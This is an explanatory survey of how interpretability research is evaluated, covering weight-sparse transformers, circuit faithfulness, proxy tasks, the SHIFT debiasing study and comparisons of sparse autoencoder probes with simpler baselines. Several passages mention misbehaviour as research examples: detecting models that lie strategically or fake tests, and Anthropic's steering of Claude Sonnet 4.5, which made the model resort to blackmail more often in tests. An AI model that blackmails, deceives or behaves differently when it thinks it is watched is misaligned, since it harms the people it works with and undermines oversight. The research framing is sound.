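The pragmatic researchers don't deny this danger, and Google DeepMind's post warns against optimising too hard for its own proxy tasks. The commenter who raised the argument suspects the two sides mainly disagree about whether ambitious research can succeed in time. The commenter would call an approach promising if it could produce worthwhile results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its results look very limited now.

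### Thinking as a subject of study

Bau sorts his lab's research by three aims. Adversarial research looks for gaps between a model's output and its internal knowledge, as a lie detector would. Empowerment research helps people keep understanding the world as AI becomes more capable, and his example is the work that taught AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters. Scientific research investigates what thinking, belief and meaning are. Although Bau defends scientific research in the talk, he considers empowerment the most important of the three.

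His case for the science is that humans used to be the only clear example of rational thought. AI is another, and researchers can take it apart and inspect every calculation and every moment of its learning. He compares this to the discovery that the Earth isn't the centre of the universe. He lists studies of how models store facts, how they represent functions and whether they represent meaning separately from any particular language. He thinks people should pursue these questions even without a practical reason.

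Gao's team has a similar hope. Its forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which announced the paper of the same name, suggests that a fully understood model as capable as GPT-3 could greatly help researchers develop a general theory of cognition.

Google DeepMind replies that researchers who simply want scientific understanding have less need to explain how their work will help, but should still test their insights on objective tasks. This seems right, because a false account of thinking has no scientific value. The argument from intrinsic value is therefore an answer to Krishnan, who asks what further goal an interpretation serves, but not to Marks, who asks how researchers know the interpretation is true. A safety team also can't use the argument to decide how much of its budget should go to such work.

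Language models are also a less independent second example than Jupiter was for Galileo, because they learned from human writing. A structure that people and models share may come from the text rather than from the nature of thought.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao's main example of recent progress is his own team's paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The team trained small language models, similar to GPT-2, to predict Python code using weights that are almost all zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the others to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron in an ordinary, or dense, model has thousands of connections. With so few available in a sparse model, training is less likely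 to spread a concept across many neurons.

The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of some code, such as whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The program learned which nodes to keep (neurons, or the channels through which a layer reads and writes) and froze the rest at their average activations. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, where the loss is the average of −ln *p* and *p* is the probability the circuit assigns to the right answer. This corresponds to a typical *p* of about 86%. Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

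The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head (a part that moves information between tokens) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The model then predicts the matching mark.

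Gao and colleagues checked their circuits by freezing everything outside them, and the circuits could still do the tasks. When the researchers disabled only the circuits, the models did much worse. They also used one explanation to predict a mistake. Python lists use square brackets and can contain other lists, so a model has to work out how many brackets to close. The circuit for this task averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An illusory explanation would be unlikely to predict this, so the successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuits is.

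The team examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. One part of that test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's activation with its activation on another input, which disturbs the network more than replacing it with an average does.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because modern chips work best on solid blocks of numbers. The team has struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and it doesn't expect to ever train a leading model this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train new models a downside, but accepts it because it makes the circuits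 so clean.

Researchers might get around the inefficiency of sparse models by training one alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early experiment, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

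*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) reports a partial replication with models trained on simple stories. Drori found that sparse models usually did have smaller circuits, but that pruning could produce circuits the full model didn't use. He tested this with a nonsense task, in which "when rita went to the woods," should continue with "when", and the same words about Leo should continue with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes.

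In another of Drori's tasks, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. All the examples used for pruning paired a male name with a female one. Many of the resulting circuits chose the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's, so they failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time in those cases, so it must have been using some other method.

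Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. Unlike the original, his version set unwanted nodes to zero instead of their average, because he found that this gave smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have been more faithful. A commenter proposed a tougher test, in which the circuit must still work when an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch back on.

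These results complicate the argument about signals. Small circuits that perform well were supposed to indicate understanding, but they became a less reliable indicator when a program optimised for them. Optimising for a measure can therefore make it less reliable in ambitious research, just as it can with a practical probe.

A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), avoided choosing tasks by studying a sample of nonzero weights. The researchers set each weight to zero in turn and recorded where the model's predictions changed, and a language model then wrote a rule describing those places. A weight passed only if, on new text, restoring it where the rule applied undid at least three quarters of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most a quarter. About 15% and 10% of the weights passed in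 two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. This is good evidence that sparsity makes individual weights easier to interpret. But most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed, and the rules describe when a weight matters without explaining what it does.

Researchers can also make an existing model sparse instead of training a new one, but the converted model may not work the same way as the original. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared GPT-2's most important attention heads before and after its attention was made sparse, and found that only about 40–50% were the same. A correct explanation of the sparse model could therefore be wrong about the model people use.

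### Whether full understanding is possible

One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked Gao what he meant by "ambitious". If the goal is for one person to answer any question about a model unaided, the commenter thinks it is unattainable, because models contain far more detail about the world than a person can hold. A weaker goal would be for a person to answer any particular question, given plenty of time. But to be certain of the answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which again requires understanding all the detail.

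Gao could settle for answers that are uncertain but much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this. It is hard to tell what one part of a network contributes, because other parts often compensate when a researcher disables it, and some attention heads make the answer that the rest of the network supports less likely. The commenter also wondered why anyone would still call this weaker goal ambitious rather than pragmatic.

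Gao accepts in his post that full understanding may be impossible, and defends the attempt as a large risk with a large potential benefit. He and his team also acknowledge in their paper that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

The objection is convincing against full understanding as a literal goal, but the commenter still wants most of the ambitious projects to continue, partly because they seem more likely to apply to very different AI systems. The two approaches would still differ on when to stop a project. Google DeepMind wants to judge reverse engineering by its results on practical tasks, while Gao wants to judge it by increasingly strict tests of whether an explanation matches the network. If a project improved on Gao's tests for five years without helping with any practical task, he could reasonably continue it, but Google DeepMind's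 team would probably have moved on long before.

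## Proposed criteria for a useful result

When to stop a project depends on what counts as success, and researchers have proposed several standards for success. Most require a result to help with something outside interpretability, but they differ on who must benefit and how strong the competing methods must be. Leo Gao's measures are an exception because they test how well an explanation matches the network, not how useful it is.

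### Tests with and without people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, people use the explanations to do a real job. For a system that helps with diagnosis, researchers would measure how well doctors diagnose patients when they use it. An important baseline is how much explanations written by other people would help.

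Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks and lay people, who are cheaper and easier to recruit. Researchers might show someone an explanation and an input and ask what the model will output, or show the output as well and ask what would have to change to get a different one. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. Researchers measure a formal property that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as how few features a model relies on.

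Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success in a real application as strong evidence, but they acknowledge that such experiments are expensive. They recommend using formal properties as criteria mainly where earlier experiments with people have shown that those properties matter. To find out which properties matter, they suggest building a large grid with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell records how well the method performs on the task. Patterns in the grid might predict which methods suit a new task. Filling the grid would be very expensive, because each cell needs its own experiment in a real application.

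The scheme doesn't fit mechanistic interpretability well. It measures whether an explanation helps a person, but a probe that blocks harmful requests is useful even if it explains nothing to anyone. The scheme also uses explanations written by people as its baseline, while Sam Marks wants a comparison with methods that explain nothing. An explanation could match those written by people and still perform worse than such a method.

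### How strong the competition has to be

Marks sorts practical demonstrations into three grades. In the first, a fair fight, an interpretability method beats other methods that have the same resources, on a task that may be quite artificial. In the second, a no-holds-barred contest, it beats methods that can use anything, including data that researchers collect for the purpose. In the third, a demonstration in the wild, it solves a problem that arises in practice.

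Marks asks only for fair fights, because he thinks they provide most of the evidence that an insight is real. The two higher grades also depend on which problems are likely to occur, which he thinks people can partly settle by argument. For example, a fair fight may forbid collecting extra training data. This is sensible if developers will face problems for which nobody can collect such data, and arbitrary otherwise. The researcher who sets the rules usually also invented the method, so readers should check whether the rules favour it.

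Casper uses similar grades: toy demonstrations, useful engineering and net benefit to safety. Marks notes that the two lists don't match exactly. For example, a method that made a commercial model better at programming could earn Marks's top grade, success in the wild, but it would earn Casper's only if it also made AI safer on balance.

### Proxy tasks and the goals behind them

Google DeepMind's proxy tasks are similar to Marks's downstream tasks. But the team thinks a downstream task helps researchers find true insights, not necessarily important ones, so it also wants each task to stand in for a larger goal, which it calls a North Star. For example, researchers who want to catch AI systems that scheme might, as a step towards that, aim to detect deception in future systems. A proxy task on today's models could be to detect lies that arise naturally, such as a model's false answer when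 asked whether it faked a test.

The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success would change a researcher's mind about progress towards the goal. If it wouldn't, the researcher needs another task. This test rules out many tasks that are easy to score but only loosely connected to what safety researchers care about.

A proxy task can also test understanding. In a project the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, with the base model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct an earlier step. The base model could backtrack fairly well once given the "Wait", which suggested that the extra training had mainly taught the reasoning model when to backtrack. To test this, the researchers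 built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only decided when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The team considers baselines essential for a new method but less important for an explanation, as in this case. The main requirement for an explanation is a prediction that could easily have turned out false.

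This partly answers *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which argues that interpretability is judged in two ways, by how well it helps people understand a model and by how much it changes a chosen metric. Its author expects the metric to crowd out understanding because an improved score is easier to show. The post's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders of May 2026, which use a model trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the descriptions can include things the activations don't contain. Such a tool might improve a monitoring score and be kept for that reason, even though some of its explanations were invented.

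Researchers can catch some invented explanations by testing predictions based on them. If a tool describes a plan that the model doesn't have, that description should lead to wrong predictions about what the model does next. But the pragmatic approach doesn't require this check when the tool has already improved a score.

### Concreteness and validation

When Orgad and colleagues judge whether interpretability work is actionable, they count only decisions that people would not have made without it. They rate the work on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action. A remark that the findings could inform safety research would score low, and exact instructions would score high. Validation is the strength of the evidence that the action has worthwhile effects.

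Some work that scores low on both scales becomes useful later. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory, in which keys retrieve stored values. They recommended no action, but their idea helped other researchers develop methods for editing a model's factual knowledge, and those methods score high on both scales. Orgad and colleagues therefore call exploratory work imperative for the field. A rating on their scales describes what a paper has established so far, so a low rating is weak evidence about what the work may lead to.

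It is a strict requirement that people would not have made the decision otherwise, and it is hard to check. If a developer retrains a model after an interpretability team finds a fault, other tests might have led to the same decision a week later. The proposed measures avoid this problem by comparing results, and they vary depending on who will act.

| Who acts | What Orgad and colleagues would measure |
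|---|---|
| Developers who change a model's outputs | Advantage over standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning; whether changing the identified parts has the predicted effect; whether the finding holds for other models and settings; whether unrelated abilities survive |
| Users who decide whether to rely on an output | Whether they decide better or faster; whether they understand the explanation; whether it stays stable when the input changes slightly |
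| Regulators and safety teams | Whether the method makes audits and other controls more feasible; whether it costs less than blunt measures such as pausing deployment; whether people who are not experts can follow the results |

The measures for users resemble Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation and require experiments with people for the same reason. Orgad and colleagues cite evidence that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance. They also treat accuracy and clarity separately, because a correct description of a network may be useless to a doctor.

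The measures for policy are the least developed. A regulator may want to verify that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, but Orgad and colleagues call this problem largely unsolved, even for models with public weights. Until researchers solve it, nobody can say whether interpretability would be cheaper than a pause.

### Gao's measures of the explanation itself

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao proposes measuring feature quality and circuit faithfulness. To measure feature quality, researchers predict a feature's activations from a written explanation of when it is active, then replace the real activations in the network with the predictions. As with the scores Ryan Greenblatt discussed, the explanation is good if the network still performs well.

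Circuit faithfulness is how much of a behaviour a circuit can produce without the rest of the network. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, calculated one version of it as:

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is the average score on the task, such as how strongly a model prefers the right form of a verb. *M* is the whole model, *C* is the circuit with everything outside it fixed at its average activation, and ∅ is the model with everything fixed at its average. A result of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with no information about the particular sentence. Applying the same formula to everything except the circuit should give a result close to 0. If it doesn't, the circuit leaves out parts of the model that matter for the task.

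The team tested this on Pythia-70M, a small language model, by having it choose between singular and plural verbs. Fewer than 100 nodes from sparse autoencoders, including some that represented what the autoencoders had failed to capture, accounted for most of the model's performance. It took about 1,500 ordinary neurons to account for half. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like…", the researchers chose a circuit of 86 nodes, small enough to label by hand, but it accounted for only about a fifth of the performance (a faithfulness of 0.21).

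Fixing nodes at their averages is also a fairly lenient test. Averages over examples of the same task preserve whatever those examples have in common, so Gao's team averaged over all the training text instead. Causal scrubbing is stricter still, because the model must keep performing well when activations are swapped between any inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. The team's circuits did not fully pass this test.

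Gao admits that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can devise. Researchers therefore have to use weaker metrics, and he wants them to adopt stricter ones as their methods improve. As a sign of progress, he compares his team's circuits with one from a 2022 study of a simple language behaviour. That circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and the study did not try to explain the layers between them. His team's circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need about half a dozen channels and neurons. He grants that the comparison is imperfect because his team trained its own models to be interpretable.

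The circuits are simpler, and they passed a slightly stricter test than the earlier one. The score of zero is still a problem for anyone choosing between projects. If every method scores zero, the metric can't show which is closest to succeeding, and a weaker metric may rank them in the wrong order.

Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work, too, by its results on tasks. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by reducing the error in the reconstructed activations. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but the team couldn't say how much a somewhat smaller error helped. Faithfulness scores present the same problem, because nobody knows what an auditor could do with a circuit that scores 0.4 but not with one that scores 0.2.

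Judging an explanation by a task also has a weakness, because the task tests only the parts of the explanation that it uses. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Gao's team offered the kind of evidence that Google DeepMind accepts for an explanation. The team predicted that a long list would make a model close too few brackets, a claim about behaviour that could have been false. The remaining question is whether explaining how a model closes brackets helps achieve a goal for AI safety. Gao would answer that understanding a very small model completely should teach researchers how to understand a larger one.

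### Whether the task should come first

Google DeepMind divides projects into two types. In a focused project, researchers choose the goal and the proxy task at the start and use the task to guide their work. In an exploratory project, they follow their curiosity and look for a proxy task afterwards to check their findings. The team tries to learn within two weeks whether an exploration is working. If researchers have no task by their deadline, it advises them to extend the deadline at most once and then move on.

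Whichever type it is, the final check should measure something that can be defined without interpretability's own terms. For example, a researcher might find a sparse autoencoder feature that seems to represent awareness of being tested. The team would be more impressed if adding or subtracting a steering vector made from prompts about testing changed how often the model misbehaved.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic relies less on tasks. According to Google DeepMind, he finds them useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. His team's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates this. When the researchers steered the model towards believing that it was in real use, it resorted to blackmail more often in tests, so they knew they had found something. But it wouldn't have made sense to search for the steering vector that produced the most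 blackmail, because they might have found one that caused blackmail directly and learned nothing from it about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

They could aim only to stop the model from recognising tests, and keep the amount of misbehaviour as independent evidence. Even this didn't settle which vector to use. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead to blackmail, so the team had to keep experimenting to understand the difference.

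Google DeepMind thinks that Lindsey's team of five can work this way because the team sees new models before almost anyone else and is good at recognising promising leads. It doesn't expect most researchers to have these advantages. When its own researchers read through transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, they found the work much less productive until they had a goal in mind. Google DeepMind often recommends a compromise, in which researchers choose a tentative task, work on it for a few days and then reconsider it.

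All of this evidence comes from a handful of projects, and researchers seldom write up explorations that led nowhere. But the blackmail case does establish more generally that researchers shouldn't decide which intervention to keep by using a measurement that is meant to reveal how a model behaves.

### Proxies that stop tracking the goal

A measure tends to become less reliable when people optimise for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly admits in its reasoning that it is about to lie. The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives people strategically, so further improvement on that benchmark could be almost useless.

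The team's main remedy is for researchers to regularly attack their own results by asking what a high score might not measure and trying the method on different kinds of data. Researchers should also compare the task with the larger goal from time to time, and change or replace the task when the two diverge. For example, in the steering of Sonnet 4.5, the vector might have contained some concept related to misbehaviour, and subtracting it could have produced the bad behaviour without revealing anything. The team doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check.

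Researchers can also add conditions that make a task more like the future problem. For example, people may one day have to oversee a system whose outputs they can't reliably judge. To imitate this, researchers could agree not to read a current model's outputs and let only a weaker model see them. The team thinks it is better to wait on some problems. Future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Detecting deception in them would be extremely important, but nobody knows enough about such models to design a good proxy.

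How researchers arrived at a result can matter as much as the score. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando found features for whether a model recognises a person or thing, then tested them by steering. This made the model invent answers instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions. Someone trying to change how often a model says "I don't know" could find many vectors that do so, and most would reveal little. Obeso and Ferrando's result was more informative because they found the features without looking at whether the model refused to answer.

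These remedies depend heavily on the researcher's judgement. For example, testing a lie detector on different data is of limited help while researchers have so few natural cases of strategic deception.

### SHIFT under each standard

SHIFT is a useful case for comparing the standards, though Marks now worries that it may be an elaborate way of deleting words. Marks and colleagues designed it for classifiers that learn the wrong cue because nothing in the labelled data separates it from the right one. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. Every professor in their training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could get every label right from gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

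The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, then looked for the sparse autoencoder features that affected its decisions. They defined a feature's effect on a biography as the change in −ln *p* when the feature is set to zero, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives the correct profession. Testing every feature separately would have been slow, so they estimated the effects from gradients and found a circuit of 67 features. They read text that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. They switched off those 55 and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

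For comparison, the researchers used concept bottleneck probing, which measures how closely a biography matches each concept on a list and gives the classifier only those measurements. They also trained a classifier on balanced data to estimate the best result they could expect. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* later added a much simpler method, which deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biographies before training.

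| Method | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy in the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |
| Gendered words deleted, layer 1 | 93.7% | not given | 89.2% |
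| Gendered words deleted, layer 4 | 86.5% | not given | not given |

On the balanced test set, the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about half the time. SHIFT came close to that rate and clearly beat concept bottleneck probing. Deleting words, which requires no autoencoder, then matched the best version of SHIFT.

The match depends on which layer the classifier reads. SHIFT used layer 4, where deleting words did slightly worse than SHIFT did even before retraining. Deleting words worked better at layer 1, but someone with only the biased data would have had no direct way to find that out. As a commenter on the post argues, deleting words also requires a person to know that gender is the problem, while SHIFT could in principle reveal a cue that nobody had noticed. But Marks and colleagues built the biased data and knew what they were looking for, so their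 experiment doesn't show that SHIFT can do this.

Other results suggest that SHIFT was mostly doing the same thing as word deletion. Ten of the 55 features came from the point where the model has looked up each token but not yet processed the context. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% for switching off the other 45.

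Before the post about word deletion appeared, two papers had reused the task without the human judgement that had connected it with understanding. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) tried SHIFT with more specialised autoencoders and again beat concept bottleneck probing. Its method chose the features that mattered most for predicting gender on the balanced set, instead of asking a person which features were irrelevant. SHIFT was meant to work without that set. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic score for autoencoders, with a language model as the judge of which features a person could interpret. Scores with and without this judge were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.81), and a faster version omitted the judge, so an autoencoder can score well even if nobody has tried to understand its features.

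In June 2026, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* still used Bias in Bios to test a new method. It compared the method with SHIFT, concept bottleneck probing and several other classifiers, but its baselines did not include deleting gendered words.

| Standard | Does the original SHIFT experiment meet it? |
|---|---|
| Application-grounded evaluation | No. Nobody who needed such a classifier took part. |
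| Human-grounded evaluation | Partly. Crowdworkers found circuit features easier to interpret than neurons, but in the grammar experiments. |
| Functionally grounded evaluation | Partly. The researchers calculated faithfulness, but also for grammar. |
| Marks: fair fight | Doubtful. SHIFT beat the original baseline, but word deletion does about as well for anyone who knows the cue. |
| Marks: no holds barred | No. Marks accepts that SHIFT would lose to the collection of better data. |
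| Marks: in the wild | No. The researchers created the problem by selecting the data. |
| Casper's grades | A toy demonstration. |
| Google DeepMind: proxy for a larger goal | Weakly. The goal is clear, but success on this task says little about it. |
| Orgad and colleagues: concreteness | High. The paper specifies every step. |
| Orgad and colleagues: validation | Moderate. The effect is large, but the model is small and the task easy. |
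| Gao: feature quality | Partly. People's judgements of the features were useful, which is weaker evidence than predicting activations. |
| Gao: circuit faithfulness | Partly. Switching off the features had the intended effect, which is a weaker test than causal scrubbing. |

The larger goal came from a worry about training advanced models with human feedback. The training data may not distinguish behaviour that people want from behaviour that only looks good to them, just as the biographies didn't distinguish profession from gender. Deleting a few words was enough to remove the wrong cue, so under Google DeepMind's test, SHIFT's success should change a researcher's mind very little. It would be encouraging if removing the cue had required the kind of concept that a model works out from context.

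*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* finds fault with the dataset and does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. It suggests using SHIFT to improve a probe for deception, or to remove a preference for flattery from a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. Deleting words would probably fail on both tasks, because no short list of words identifies deception or flattery. If SHIFT succeeded, it would have beaten word deletion in a fair comparison on a problem much closer to the one that motivated it.

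## Comparisons with simpler methods on the same task

SHIFT looked less impressive next to the simpler method of deleting the gendered words, and sparse autoencoders have had similar results on other tasks. Between October 2024 and March 2025, four teams compared them with simpler methods for classifying text, steering a model and removing knowledge from it. The simpler methods did better in most of the comparisons, sometimes narrowly and sometimes by a factor of five. Later studies have closed part of the gap, mostly by changing how they choose features or when they act on them.

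### Detecting harmful requests

In their March 2025 report, Smith and colleagues tested autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in requests that use unfamiliar jailbreaks. They chose this task because people outside interpretability care about it and because autoencoders might have an advantage on it. They would have considered the test a success if a probe built from autoencoder features had beaten an ordinary linear probe, or had come close while working in a noticeably different way.

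The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The researchers wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks and turned some alarming prompts into harmless ones, for instance by asking the model only to count the words. The test data came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 of these test examples.

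The team expected the autoencoder to do better on the unfamiliar examples. An ordinary probe can use every activation, so it may pick up accidental differences between the two training collections. A probe limited to a few recognisable concepts should have fewer chances to do so.

Instead, the ordinary probe did better on the unfamiliar data. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random harmful request than to a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes that combined about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

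Part of the reason is that the autoencoder lost information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its AUC on unfamiliar data fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with an autoencoder whose training included chat data. The rest may be because harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would work poorly, or because these autoencoders failed to learn the right concepts. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the second problem seems fixable with better training.

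The autoencoder also could not have done visibly better than tie on this task, because the score to beat was 0.999. The result is still informative because the researchers had predicted that the autoencoder's features would generalise better than the ordinary probe, and they generalised worse.

The autoencoder helped the ordinary probe by exposing a fault in the training data. Early in the project, an autoencoder feature that seemed to respond to question marks separated the two training collections very well. The researchers then noticed that only Alpaca contained questions, and they removed such differences from the data before training any of the final probes. They aren't sure they would have noticed the fault without the autoencoder unless they had read through the data by hand.

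### A test on 113 datasets

A single task may suit one method badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two answers and trained a probe on those. They compared this probe with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, from logistic regression (the usual linear probe) to a small neural network.

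They tested whether adding autoencoder probes would help someone who already had the five standard methods. For each dataset, they chose the best method on one set of examples and recorded its score on another, first with only the standard methods as options and then with the autoencoder probes included. Choosing on separate examples kept them from reporting whichever of many autoencoders happened to do best on the final test.

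With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the average because a method is sometimes chosen by luck and then does worse on the final test. The researchers expected ready-made concepts to help mainly when the training data were poor, so they cut the data to as few as two examples, made one of the answers rare, and flipped up to half of the training labels. On average, the autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

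The researchers also tested eight datasets in which the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, and logistic regression generally did better there too. One dataset asked whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A feature described as responding to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 on the same sentences translated into French. The feature responded to the English words rather than the idea of the room, which its description did not indicate.

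These results contradicted a 2024 report by Anthropic researchers, who had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues think part of the difference came from the baseline. Their own probes read the activations only at the last token, and the autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Anthropic's probes had used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the autoencoder probes' share of wins rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they made a comparable improvement to the baseline, using a probe that also learns which tokens to read.

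If the researchers had stopped at 19.6%, their paper would have been much more encouraging. They had written a more favourable post some months earlier, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the new results as "substantially more negative".

The same thing happened when they used autoencoders to find faults in data. CoLA is a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text conflicted with many of the labels, and those labels often looked wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote differed from the label for a quarter of them. But they later found that logistic regression also flagged bad labels. The feature did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but the two were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must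 have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. They were clearly better at reconstructing activations, so reconstruction quality seems to be a poor guide to performance on tasks like these.

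### Detecting personal information

The best-known result on the other side comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. In October 2025, its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* described probes that find personal information in text handled by the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Goodfire reports that probes on autoencoder features generalized from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes did.

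It also reports that the probes did about as well as language models prompted for the same job, at between a fifteenth and a five-hundredth of the cost, according to Goodfire. This saving is a good reason to use a probe, but it is weak evidence for autoencoders, because an ordinary probe is also far cheaper than a language model. The better performance on real data is the evidence for autoencoders specifically.

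Even that advantage seems to depend on the setting. According to the notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire, autoencoder features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations, including on tasks involving personal information, hallucinations and harmful intent. Both statements can be true if the autoencoder helps mainly when the training data are artificial and the real data look different. Smith and colleagues hoped for this kind of advantage and did not find it, though their baseline left less room for improvement.

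### Steering a model towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in text and making a model write about it. It used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For each layer studied, it took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of autoencoder features for Gemma 2, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it.

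In the steering task, the model followed ordinary instructions while each method tried to work a concept into the answer. A language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (*c*), for following the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

The score is zero if any of the three is zero, so a method gains nothing by producing gibberish that contains the concept. A method that works on a model's internals would have counted as a success if it had matched prompting or fine-tuning, the standard ways to control a model.

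| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
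| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
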